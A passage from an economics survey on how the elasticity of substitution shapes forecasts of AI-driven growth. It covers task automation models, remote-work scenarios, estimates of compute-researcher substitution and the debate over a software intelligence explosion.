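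A higher σ makes automation look more important, because concentrating workers on fewer tasks adds more to labour-augmenting productivity. At σ = 0.5, this concentration adds 3.4 points a year, more than the entire increase to be explained. Workers and all other sources of progress must then have made the economy less productive by at least 0.9% a year, which would roughly halve productivity over 73 years. A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen if automation had stopped. This is hard to believe, so a σ of 0.5 and ChatGPT's dates are unlikely to both be right.

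A σ of 0.5 with an automation rate of 1.2% fits the same data about as well as a σ of 0.3 with a rate of 1.7%, so σ need not be 0.3. As with capital and labour, the data constrain only a combination of the elasticity and the direction of technical change, and here the information about the direction comes from a language model.

Halving the automation rate reduces the lower bound on the machines' lead to almost zero. By the same formula, the lower bound on the loss from freezing automation would then be at most a few percent of productivity growth. The true loss could still be large, but there would no longer be evidence that it is. The 87% therefore depends more on ChatGPT's dates than on the choice between 0.1 and 0.3. It has also changed between drafts. In the January draft, the machines' lead was at least 5 points and the loss was essentially all productivity growth.

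### Two forecasts with the same elasticity

For the forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Research uses the same goods and services as everything else, so automating production also automates research. More output allows more research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines then take over more tasks, which raises output again. This feedback loop is weaker when tasks are strong complements and when new ideas are hard to find.

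If machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points, growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

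All of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the pace at which machines improve and take over tasks. Both use a σ of 0.3, and both make the same assumptions about population growth and the difficulty of finding ideas. But σ affects how much a faster pace matters. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for the strength of the feedback loop:

Φ ≈ [p + x/(1−σ)] / g

Here g is the growth of total output, which they set at 3% a year, and p is 0.5%, a figure they chose "via introspection". Φ (phi) is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output rises by one percent and pays for more research. If Φ is above one, each round of the loop is larger than the last and growth explodes. Applying the rule to other values gives:

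| Tasks automated each year, as a share of those people still do | Φ if σ = 0.1 | Φ if σ = 0.3 | Φ if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the historical estimate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Within these ranges, the pace of automation matters more than σ. It would take an increase in σ from 0.3 to 0.7 to match the effect of the computer industry's pace. At the historical pace, however, σ determines whether growth eventually explodes, and the threshold is about 0.32, very close to the assumed value. Jones and Tonetti's more exact calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for the slow forecast, which implies that growth settles at 19% a year in the distant future. With a σ of 0.1, the rule of thumb implies about 4%. So we can infer little about long-run growth from the slow forecast for this century.

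Even the modest acceleration in the slow forecast may not come from AI. To match the historical record with workers improving by 0.5% a year, Jones and Tonetti need other productivity to fall by 0.6% a year. In their forecasts this decline slowly fades to zero, which would eventually add 0.6 percentage points to growth even if automation never sped up. The whole predicted increase in growth by 2075 is 0.5 points, and they do not separate the effect of the fading decline from that of automation.

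Jones later raised the fast forecast, showing slides in May in which growth reaches 13% instead of just under 10%. Bayesian Investor, writing in July, gives the same 13% for 2040 but reports that the paper now uses a σ of 0.2. If so, forecast growth rose even though the elasticity fell, which can happen when economists refit the rest of the model to the same history.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes Jones's slower forecast almost entirely to the elasticity rather than the automation rate. But the two forecasts differ widely even with the same σ, which contradicts this. The post's better objection is that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether recent AI has changed the pace.

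### Shorter forecasts that use 0.5

A low elasticity also reduces estimates for the next few years. Anthropic (2026) examined how people used its Claude models in November 2025 and how often the models succeeded. It had earlier estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, allowing for Claude's failures reduces this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up reduces it further, to between 0.6 and 0.8. The calculation reportedly sets σ between tasks at 0.5.

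The effect of σ depends on how much faster AI makes the other tasks. Suppose that AI speeds up half of a job, and that the worker can divide the day between tasks as needed:

| AI makes half the job faster by a factor of | Output multiplied by, if σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The elasticity has almost no effect on the result when improvements are small, but largely determines it when they are very large. Better models fail less often, so they should shrink Anthropic's first correction. They should also make the second, which depends on the elasticity, more important.

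*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, also uses 0.5. Charles Jones, a coauthor, assumes 0.3 in another paper published the same year. Korinek and colleagues trace their value through Acemoglu and Restrepo to Humlum's estimate for Danish firms. Humlum's model uses the same σ for materials as for workers, so the estimate is weak support for a value applied to AI.

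These forecasts apply σ to individual pieces of work as well as to kinds of work. If AI reviews one contract and a lawyer reviews another, the forecasts treat the two reviews as complements, with the same σ of 0.5 as between contract review and nursing. This is partly reasonable, because a company that needs one contract reviewed gains nothing from the review of another company's contract. But the assumption rules out a firm simply buying more AI reviews in place of human ones.

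In the middle scenario, by the start of 2030 AI can help with 30% of the work people do, and people use it for 40% of that work, where it cuts costs by about 36%. Total factor productivity rises by 3.2% to a first approximation, which doesn't involve σ, and by 2.9% in the exact solution. The elasticity has more influence on who does the work. When AI makes workers 10% more productive at a task, demand for the task rises by only about 5%, so the task takes fewer workers and some have to find other jobs.

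The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it saves. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the mildest scenario, 8.3% higher in the middle one and 32% higher in the most extreme, where growth reaches 15% a year. As in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, outcomes vary widely even though the assumed elasticity stays the same.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

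Research contributes little even in the extreme scenario. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy spends a given share of GDP on research, so AI increases research spending only in proportion to GDP. They also choose the path of AI progress in advance, so faster research doesn't produce better AI.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore cannot generate the explosive acceleration described in a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek himself (an earlier version was titled *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*). Both papers accept that bottlenecks exist, but Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

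In Jones and Tonetti's fast forecast, growth can explode even with a σ of 0.3. In one version, people always keep some essential tasks, though a shrinking share of them, and capital's share of income settles at about 36%. Growth still explodes because machines take over the remaining tasks faster and faster. In a simplified calculation that tracks only the feedback loop, the explosion comes 23 years after the start. In the full simulation it takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to the bottlenecks.

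## Estimates made for AI: remote work and AI research

Jones and Tonetti, and Korinek and colleagues, took their elasticities from studies of ordinary machinery and Danish robots. Economists have very little data for estimating a value for AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, tries values of σ between AI and workers from 0.8 to 1.6, because existing estimates concern traditional capital. That range leaves open whether AI and workers are complements or substitutes. A few researchers have tried to estimate σ for work that AI might take over, starting with work that people can do from home.

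### Automating remote work

In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett asked what would happen if AI could do everything people can do remotely with a computer, while robots still could not do physical work. He had the language model GPT-4o classify the tasks in the O*NET database, and it labelled 34% of them as remote. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages. In Barnett's data, only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote. Many remote tasks, such as a nurse's record-keeping, therefore belong to jobs that also require someone on site.

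Barnett puts remote and non-remote work into a CES function and uses the pandemic to estimate σ between them. In early 2020 about a third of American workers started working from home, and GDP fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett thinks much of the fall came from people who stopped working altogether. If remote and non-remote work were strong complements, such a sudden shift to remote work should have reduced GDP more. If 10% of workers were at home before the pandemic and 35% during it, all earning the same wage, the CES function would predict a 22% fall in output with a σ of 0.5, but a fall of less than 2% with a σ of 12.9.

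Barnett gets a value of 12.9 by fitting the function to American data. He says to take it with a "huge grain of salt", because the data cover one country since 2008 and the model does not seem robust.

A bigger problem is that the pandemic changed where people did their tasks much more than which tasks they did. Accountants working from home still did accounting, and hospitals still needed nurses and did not replace them with accountants. The small fall in output is good evidence that many office jobs don't need an office, but it is weak evidence about σ between accounting and nursing.

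Barnett uses the pandemic result only as a sign that σ is well above one. He considers scenarios with σ at 0.5, the value he took from food, and at 10. In both, AI multiplies remote work by 100 to 1,000, and half of the displaced workers move to non-remote tasks. Running ten billion digital workers would take the equivalent of about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips at maximum efficiency.

The low case can be checked by hand. With σ at 0.5 and a remote share of 34%, nearly unlimited remote work multiplies output by 1/0.66, or about 1.5. If half of the displaced workers move to non-remote jobs, the non-remote workforce grows from 66 to 83 out of every 100 workers, which multiplies output by another 1.26. The combined factor is 1.9, which matches Barnett's finding that output roughly doubles. If that took ten years, annual growth would be about 7%. With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use,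 output would rise by only about 50%, so 0.5 is not the "pessimistic lower bound" that Barnett calls it.

In the high case, where σ is 10, Barnett finds that output grows more than tenfold. By the same calculation, output grows about 31-fold if remote work increases 100-fold, and about 300-fold if it increases 1,000-fold. At this σ, remote and in-person work are almost interchangeable, so more remote work, such as accounting, can make up for a shortage of in-person work, such as plumbing.

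Workers are the only inputs in Barnett's function, so neither scenario includes buildings or machines. If capital earns a third of income and stays in its present tasks, the low case gives an increase of 46% instead of 90%. More investment could close the gap, but that would take time.

Barnett anticipates part of the objection about accountants. He accepts that the economy may have coped because people could already do a large share of tasks remotely, rather than because σ is high. He replies that the distinction hardly matters, since a larger remote share would also give AI more work to take over. This reply supports a large gain from automating remote work, but not the tenfold gain that Barnett considers more likely. If the remote share is 46%, as Dingel and Neiman's wage figure suggests, and σ is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.6. A tenfold increase at that elasticity would require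 a remote share of 75%.

### Computing power and researchers at AI companies

AI research is remote work that could have much larger effects than other kinds, because better AI can do more research. AI research also needs computing power, or "compute", to test ideas. If σ between researchers and compute is above one, more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully, but if it is below one, compute is a bottleneck.

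Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They apply the usual first-order condition to research compute K and staff H:

log(K/H) = constant + σ log(w/r)

where w is the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimate a σ of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. Compute and researchers would then be strong substitutes.

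This version treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But an experiment that was informative for a small model in 2018 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number is proportional to K/T, where T is the compute used for training that year. The condition becomes

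log(K/H) = constant + σ log(w/r) + (1−σ) log T

With the extra term, the estimate of σ drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments can be combined only in fixed proportions.

The result reverses because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose that the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, companies use 1,000 times as much compute for both training and research, and staff grows by a factor of 2.5. Compute per employee then rises 400-fold, which implies a σ of 2.6. But each large experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the number of experiments per employee falls to 0.4 times what it was. That implies a σ of only 0.2. Spending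 shifts from staff to compute in both versions. By the share rule, this shift points to substitutes if the price of the input is falling, as it is for compute, and to complements if the price is rising, as it is for large experiments.

### How much the data can settle

Whitfill and Wu have no data on research compute over time. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute, and they apply this ratio to every company in every year. An error in the level of the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over time would. If research compute in the example above had started equal to training compute and then fallen to a third of it, the two estimates would be 2.1 and 0.4 instead of 2.6 and 0.2.

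An additional problem with the second version is that the fixed ratio keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the regression cannot measure how companies respond when they run more or fewer of them. Because research compute is always a third of training compute, the same variable also appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate of −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, the number of staff hardly varies with relative prices. The near-perfect fit of this version (an R² of 0.98) is therefore no reason to trust the estimate.

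Another estimate suggests that the ratio of experimental to training compute is far from certain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That would make experimental compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it, although the two sources may define experiments and training differently.

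The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu repeat the estimates with different samples and methods:

| Version | Observations | σ between compute and staff | σ between large experiments and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
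| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict pay | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but with different compute prices the first estimate falls below one. The second estimate stays near zero or below in every row, though every row uses the same fixed ratio. Whitfill and Wu note that the first version rests on somewhat better data, but if that version were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. This is a good argument against the first version, but it doesn't show that the second is right. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

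### Can AI research speed itself up on fixed hardware?

The answer matters because of a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any additional chips. Whitfill and Wu describe the quality of algorithms, A, with the equation

improvement in A per year = constant × A^φ × F^λ

where F is research effort, a CES combination of compute and researchers. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that better algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers.

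If σ between compute and researchers is above one, research effort grows along with the number of AI researchers, and progress explodes if φ + λ is above one. If σ is one, progress explodes if φ + (1−γ)λ is above one, where γ is the weight of compute in research. If σ is below one, the fixed stock of compute caps research effort, so progress explodes only if φ alone is above one. But then a fixed team of human researchers would also make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With φ at 0.4, λ at 0.8 and γ at 0.5, for example, progress would explode only if σ were above one.

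Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, the debate relied on studies of other industries. An Epoch AI essay used the σ of 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval had estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing. It argued that this was low enough to stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold, while acknowledging that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited AI researchers and today's compute, if compute and researchers have equal weight:

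| σ between compute and researchers | Maximum speed of progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant cognitive labour. For example, they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This range is a judgement about AI research rather than an estimate from data. Epoch AI also relied on judgement when it chose a figure from factories.

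He also argues that estimates from other industries describe what happens when firms hire more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. The ratio of labour to capital in those studies also typically varies only about twofold, while an explosion would increase cognitive labour many thousandfold.

He also objects that compute matters only because it allows experiments, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow, and the ceiling rises even if σ is below one. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this benefit cancels out because the largest models also become more powerful, and the experiments have to use correspondingly more powerful models.

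Davidson doubts that research depends so heavily on large experiments. Over the past decade, the size of the largest models grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments at that scale, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against a σ of zero. But according to a study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), algorithms became about 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If most algorithmic gains need ever larger models, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

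Davidson gives most weight to the objection that compute-heavy experiments are only one route to better AI. He raises the possibility that developers could also make substantial progress by extrapolating from small experiments or by improving the software around a model. Compute prevents an explosion only if it limits every route.

Davidson defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He puts the chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He expects the exact value of σ to matter mainly in the later stages, but even within his preferred range it makes a threefold difference fairly early on. By the formula behind the table, multiplying cognitive labour by 1,000 speeds up progress 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is one. Multiplying cognitive labour by 100,000 speeds it up 20-fold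 and 316-fold, respectively.

### New evidence in 2026

Tadepalli models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, with AI doing a growing share of them. In this model, a software explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. It also requires the compute needed to run AI to fall quickly enough for a fixed number of chips to run more and more AI researchers.

For σ between research tasks, Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. With that value, progress in taking over tasks is about 3.45 times as fast as it needs to be. With σ at zero and the other figures unchanged, it would still be 1.35 times as fast. Progress in making AI cheaper to run is only 1.07 times as fast as required, and this ratio doesn't depend on σ. In simulations that draw σ from between 0 and 0.83, both kinds of progress are fast enough in 49% of cases. Learning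 the true σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether both are fast enough, while learning the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45%.

This does not settle the dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI, because Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute they need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

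Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the current strength of the feedback. They measure AI capabilities with an index compiled by Epoch AI, and doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, that 4.5-point rise must roughly double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity only about 1.5-fold. They warn that the 9% figure is very rough and has been rising. How long it can keep rising depends on σ, because a low σ would weaken the feedback as experiments become the bottleneck.

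The most direct way to measure σ would be for AI companies to randomly vary how much staff and compute they give research teams, though Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also call for experiments because existing data and assumptions are so weak.

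### Coding and other research work

Researchers also divide their time between writing code and other work, such as choosing which experiments to run. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this division to work out how much AI was speeding up researchers at Anthropic. He started from Anthropic's report in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

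Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that they divide their time between the two kinds of work in the most productive way. For each σ between coding and other work, there is only one speed-up in coding that would produce eight times as much code:

| σ between coding and other work | Coding becomes faster by a factor of | Share of time now spent coding | Total research output multiplied by |
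|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At a σ of 0.3, researchers would have moved nearly all of their time out of coding, and they would have to be extraordinarily productive in the little coding time left. At a σ of zero, code output could have at most doubled. Kwa considers it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

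The gain in total output is between 2.5 and 3.1 in every possible row, so σ hardly affects it. This is partly a coincidence, because the effects of σ on coding speed and on the value of extra code nearly cancel out at the number eight. Kwa cannot observe the speed-up in coding directly, so he infers it from the amount of code people produce. He argues that code output is a better guide to the overall gain than the speed-up, because it also reflects how people reallocate their time.

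The lower limit on σ depends on whether the new code is comparable to the old. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, with a wide margin of error. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, its real output rose about 4.4-fold. A σ of 0.3 would then require coding to be only about 20 times as fast, which is within Kwa's limit, although researchers would spend just 11% of their time coding. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suspects that much of the extra code is also of little value and that the true increase may be closer to 2.5-fold. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

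When researchers get faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula in which σ between labour and compute is one and labour has a weight of 0.55. A 2.83-fold speedup for researchers then makes progress 1.77 times as fast. If σ between labour and compute were near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the same speedup for researchers would barely affect progress.

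### An elasticity derived from the cost of AI

Economists can estimate σ between AI and labour in computer vision from the cost of AI, rather than from past spending. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a firm must pay to train or adapt a model for each task before running it, which favours large firms. Suppose that adapting a model costs $100,000 a year, running it costs $2 per hour of work replaced, and a worker costs $30 an hour. The model pays for itself only if it replaces about 3,600 hours a year, or roughly two full-time workers. If both AI costs halve, about 1,700 hours are enough, so firms with one full-time worker on the task start to adopt it.

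Lashkari and colleagues estimate the training and running costs using scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the compute that goes into it. They estimate one of these laws by adapting vision models themselves. According to their March 2026 draft, they used language models to rate how complex each vision task is and how many errors it can tolerate. They then match their economic model to the share of American firms using computer vision in 2023 and assume that computing costs keep falling at their recent rate.

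In the projection, 23% of firms use computer vision by 2035, and these firms employ 60% of workers. The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above one and falls below one as automation increases. As AI keeps getting cheaper, labour's share of income therefore falls and then recovers, consistent with the share rule. Wages rise throughout, and output is about 7% higher by 2075.

The task models suggest that the elasticity falls because fewer suitable tasks remain to be automated, which moves it towards the elasticity between tasks. An economist who measured σ during the early years and treated it as constant would wrongly predict that labour's share would keep falling.

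The projection covers only computer vision and depends on estimated costs and on ratings by language models, so the timing of the change is uncertain. The March draft attributed roughly 75% of the differences between tasks in AI's cost advantage to the scale at which firms perform them, and the May version lowered this to about 63%.

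## Why applying past estimates to AI is disputed

In Lashkari and colleagues' projection for computer vision, σ between labour and AI starts above one and ends below it. If σ can change that much within one technology, a value estimated from twentieth-century factories may not hold for AI. Those who raise this objection disagree about the direction of the error. Some think the old estimates lead people to underestimate AI, and others think that using any single value obscures bottlenecks that will appear later.

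### Small changes in the data, large changes in the forecast

Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that economists chose the CES function, which holds σ constant, because its mathematics is convenient rather than because data support its exact shape. Davidson also argues that nobody has tested the function over the range that AI forecasts require.

The range matters because σ has little effect on output when inputs change modestly. Suppose one input earns a third of income and the others stay fixed:

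| Increase in the input | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10-fold | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.50 | 10 | 126 |

When one input doubles, an economy with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2 produces only 8% more than one with a σ of 0.5. When that input grows a thousandfold, the first economy produces 84 times as much as the second. An error in σ that would barely show in historical output can therefore greatly change the forecast, even if σ is constant. If σ isn't constant, its historical value may have little bearing on the forecast.

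Trammell and Korinek accept that σ between capital and labour may vary, but think a constant value below one is a helpful starting point because economists have found such values in many settings and periods. This is a reasonable basis for exploring ideas but a weaker one for forecasting, since none of those settings had a thousandfold change in the ratio of capital to labour.

### The abacus argument

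A commenter on Davidson's essay objected to the formula itself. If an AI company had today's researchers but only an abacus to calculate on, the formula would imply that unlimited computing power could speed up its research by a factor of six at most. This assumes that researchers and computing power have equal weight and that σ between them is 0.71, the value that corresponds to Epoch AI's figure from manufacturing. Modern chips have obviously sped up AI research by far more than a factor of six, so perhaps the formula also underestimates what unlimited AI researchers could do with today's chips.

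Davidson replied that equal weights make no sense in the abacus world. The weights have to reflect what a little more of each input is worth at the start, and researchers with an abacus would value a computer enormously. If computing power had 99.9% of the weight, the ceiling would be about 30 million times the original speed rather than six times. Today, AI companies pay very high salaries and also want more chips, so neither input can be close to worthless, and equal weights are a tolerable guess. Davidson's reply seems right and answers the abacus objection, because the low ceiling in the thought experiment comes from the weights, not from σ.

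The historical version of the objection is harder to answer. By the commenter's rough figures, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom. The number of researchers has grown perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, so computing power per researcher has risen at least 10,000-fold. If σ had stayed at 0.71 and nothing else had changed, spending on computing relative to researchers' pay would have fallen to about 2.5% of its original level, but it has risen.

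Davidson accepted this objection to the simple formula, which moved him further towards values of σ above 0.83. But there are two ways to keep a low σ. One is to assume that researchers have become vastly more productive, which would make effective labour grow as fast as computing power. Nobody can check this assumption without already knowing σ, which is the same identification problem as in 1978.

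Another approach is to count large experiments instead of raw computing power, as Whitfill and Wu did in one of their two estimates. The number of experiments that companies can run near the size of their largest models has changed little in a decade, and may have fallen. Davidson guesses that the effective supply of research labour rose only about tenfold over the same period, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. At a σ of 0.71, a tenfold rise would cut researchers' total pay relative to spending on experiments to 40% of its starting level. Researchers would still be well worth hiring, which roughly matches what companies do. The history is therefore strong evidence against a low, constant σ between researchers and chips, but much weaker evidence against a low σ between researchers and large experiments.

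The same commenter also imagined a company whose staff think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's. If its research would be about ten times slower, the commenter argued, it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the human level. Under the formula, with equal weights and a σ of 0.71, the slow company's research would be about four times slower, and research at a company whose staff think ten times faster would be only 2.4 times faster. This asymmetry around the present level needn't be a coincidence, because companies choose how much to spend on staff and chips, and one with far too much of either would buy more of the other. We should therefore expect companies to be near the point where both matter.

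### Machines that can do cognitive work

Most of the machines in the historical data could not draft a contract or diagnose an illness, so evidence on how forklifts replaced warehouse workers is little help in judging whether AI can replace lawyers. In Nordhaus's model, as Trammell and Korinek interpret it, AI raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) above one, for reasons the model leaves "behind the scenes". On this view, the estimate of 0.5 describes older machines, and AI could make it out of date.

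*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* questions whether the elasticity of substitution is a property of technology at all. The same machine may replace workers in one firm and assist them in another, depending on how each firm divides up the work. Bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers, and radiologists moved from reading films to planning treatment. A production function with a fixed list of inputs does not capture these changes, because the work changes under the same job title.

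The usual reply is that computers took over much cognitive work, such as arithmetic, filing and search, and became far cheaper, yet their share of income did not rise sharply. If cheap calculation could easily replace judgement or conversation, firms would have spent a growing part of their budgets on it.

This is good evidence against a high σ between the tasks that computers already did and the rest. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because it doesn't show how many tasks machines will be able to do. Even a free spreadsheet cannot interview a witness, but if an AI system can, interviewing moves from the scarce group of tasks to the plentiful one, while σ between the two groups may stay the same.

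For the same elasticity, the gain in output depends heavily on the share of income that the plentiful tasks earn. With σ between tasks at 0.3 and workers staying where they are, unlimited productivity in tasks that earn 4% of income, roughly the share of computers, raises output by 1.8%, compared with the earlier 19% for tasks that earn a third of income. If machines took over all the work that people do now, which earns about two-thirds of income, output would rise by 60% even before anyone built more factories or power stations.

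Coey suggests adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model as an input separate from ordinary capital and human labour. Software agents could then do some tasks in place of people, and their number would grow with investment in AI. This could directly ease the main drag on growth in the model, the slow growth of the human labour supply. Coey makes this case for software engineering, where AI already works somewhat like an employee. The supply of digital workers that can rewire a house is still close to zero, no matter how many agents write code.

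### Firms that change their methods

Firms can substitute more easily over time than their existing plants allow. A factory built for 50 workers and 50 machines can't do much with 100 machines, but its owner can build the next factory with a different ratio of machines to workers. Estimates that mix short-run and long-run responses will therefore be too low for a forecast several decades ahead.

Charles Jones formalised this idea in 2005. In his model, firms choose from a stock of known techniques, each needing capital and labour in nearly fixed proportions. While a firm keeps its technique, σ is at or near zero. If prices change permanently, the firm can switch to a technique with different proportions. Jones showed that σ approaches one in the long run if the efficiency of capital and the efficiency of labour in new techniques are independent draws from Pareto distributions, in which very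 large improvements are rare but not negligible.

The independence of the two efficiencies matters. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions and an Argument Against Purely Labor-Augmenting*, lets them depend on each other, as they might if a good factory design made both machines and workers more productive. The long-run production function can then be a CES function with σ different from one. The choice of techniques is therefore a reason to expect more substitution in the long run, but not necessarily an elasticity of one.

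León-Ledesma and Satchi (2018), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, replace the random draws with a smooth menu of techniques. A firm can make its labour more efficient by accepting less efficient capital, or the reverse. They give the example of a company that moves its customer support from the telephone to the web, which changes what machines and staff each contribute. With time to adjust, the elasticity between capital and labour becomes

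σ(long run) = σ(short run) + (1 − σ(short run))² / (1 − σ(short run) − η)

where η describes the menu. If η is zero, giving up 1% of one efficiency always buys the same percentage of the other. If η is negative, each further step costs more, and if it is positive, each further step costs less. Take a short-run σ of 0.2. The long-run value is 0.56 if η is −1, exactly one if η is zero, and 1.8 if η is 0.4. Under the model's assumptions the long-run value is never below the short-run one, but theory alone doesn't tell us which η is right.

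Their simulation shows what an ordinary regression would find in such an economy. They set the short-run σ at 0.2 and the long-run σ at one, and assumed that changing the balance of efficiencies by 1% reduced output by 0.1%. They then estimated σ on the simulated data from the labour condition, as many researchers do. The estimate was 0.6, an average over the transition from the short run to the long run that matches neither true value. The published estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for the United States could be averages of the same kind.

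Past estimates could also be accurate as they stand. León-Ledesma and Satchi set η to zero because this keeps income shares constant in the long run, so the long-run elasticity of one in their simulation is an assumption. They support it with evidence that labour's share in the United States moves against output over ordinary business cycles, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.43 on three measures, but not when they include swings lasting up to 50 years. The correlations are then between 0.18 and 0.36, although only one is statistically significant. In Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Spain, the correlation stays negative.

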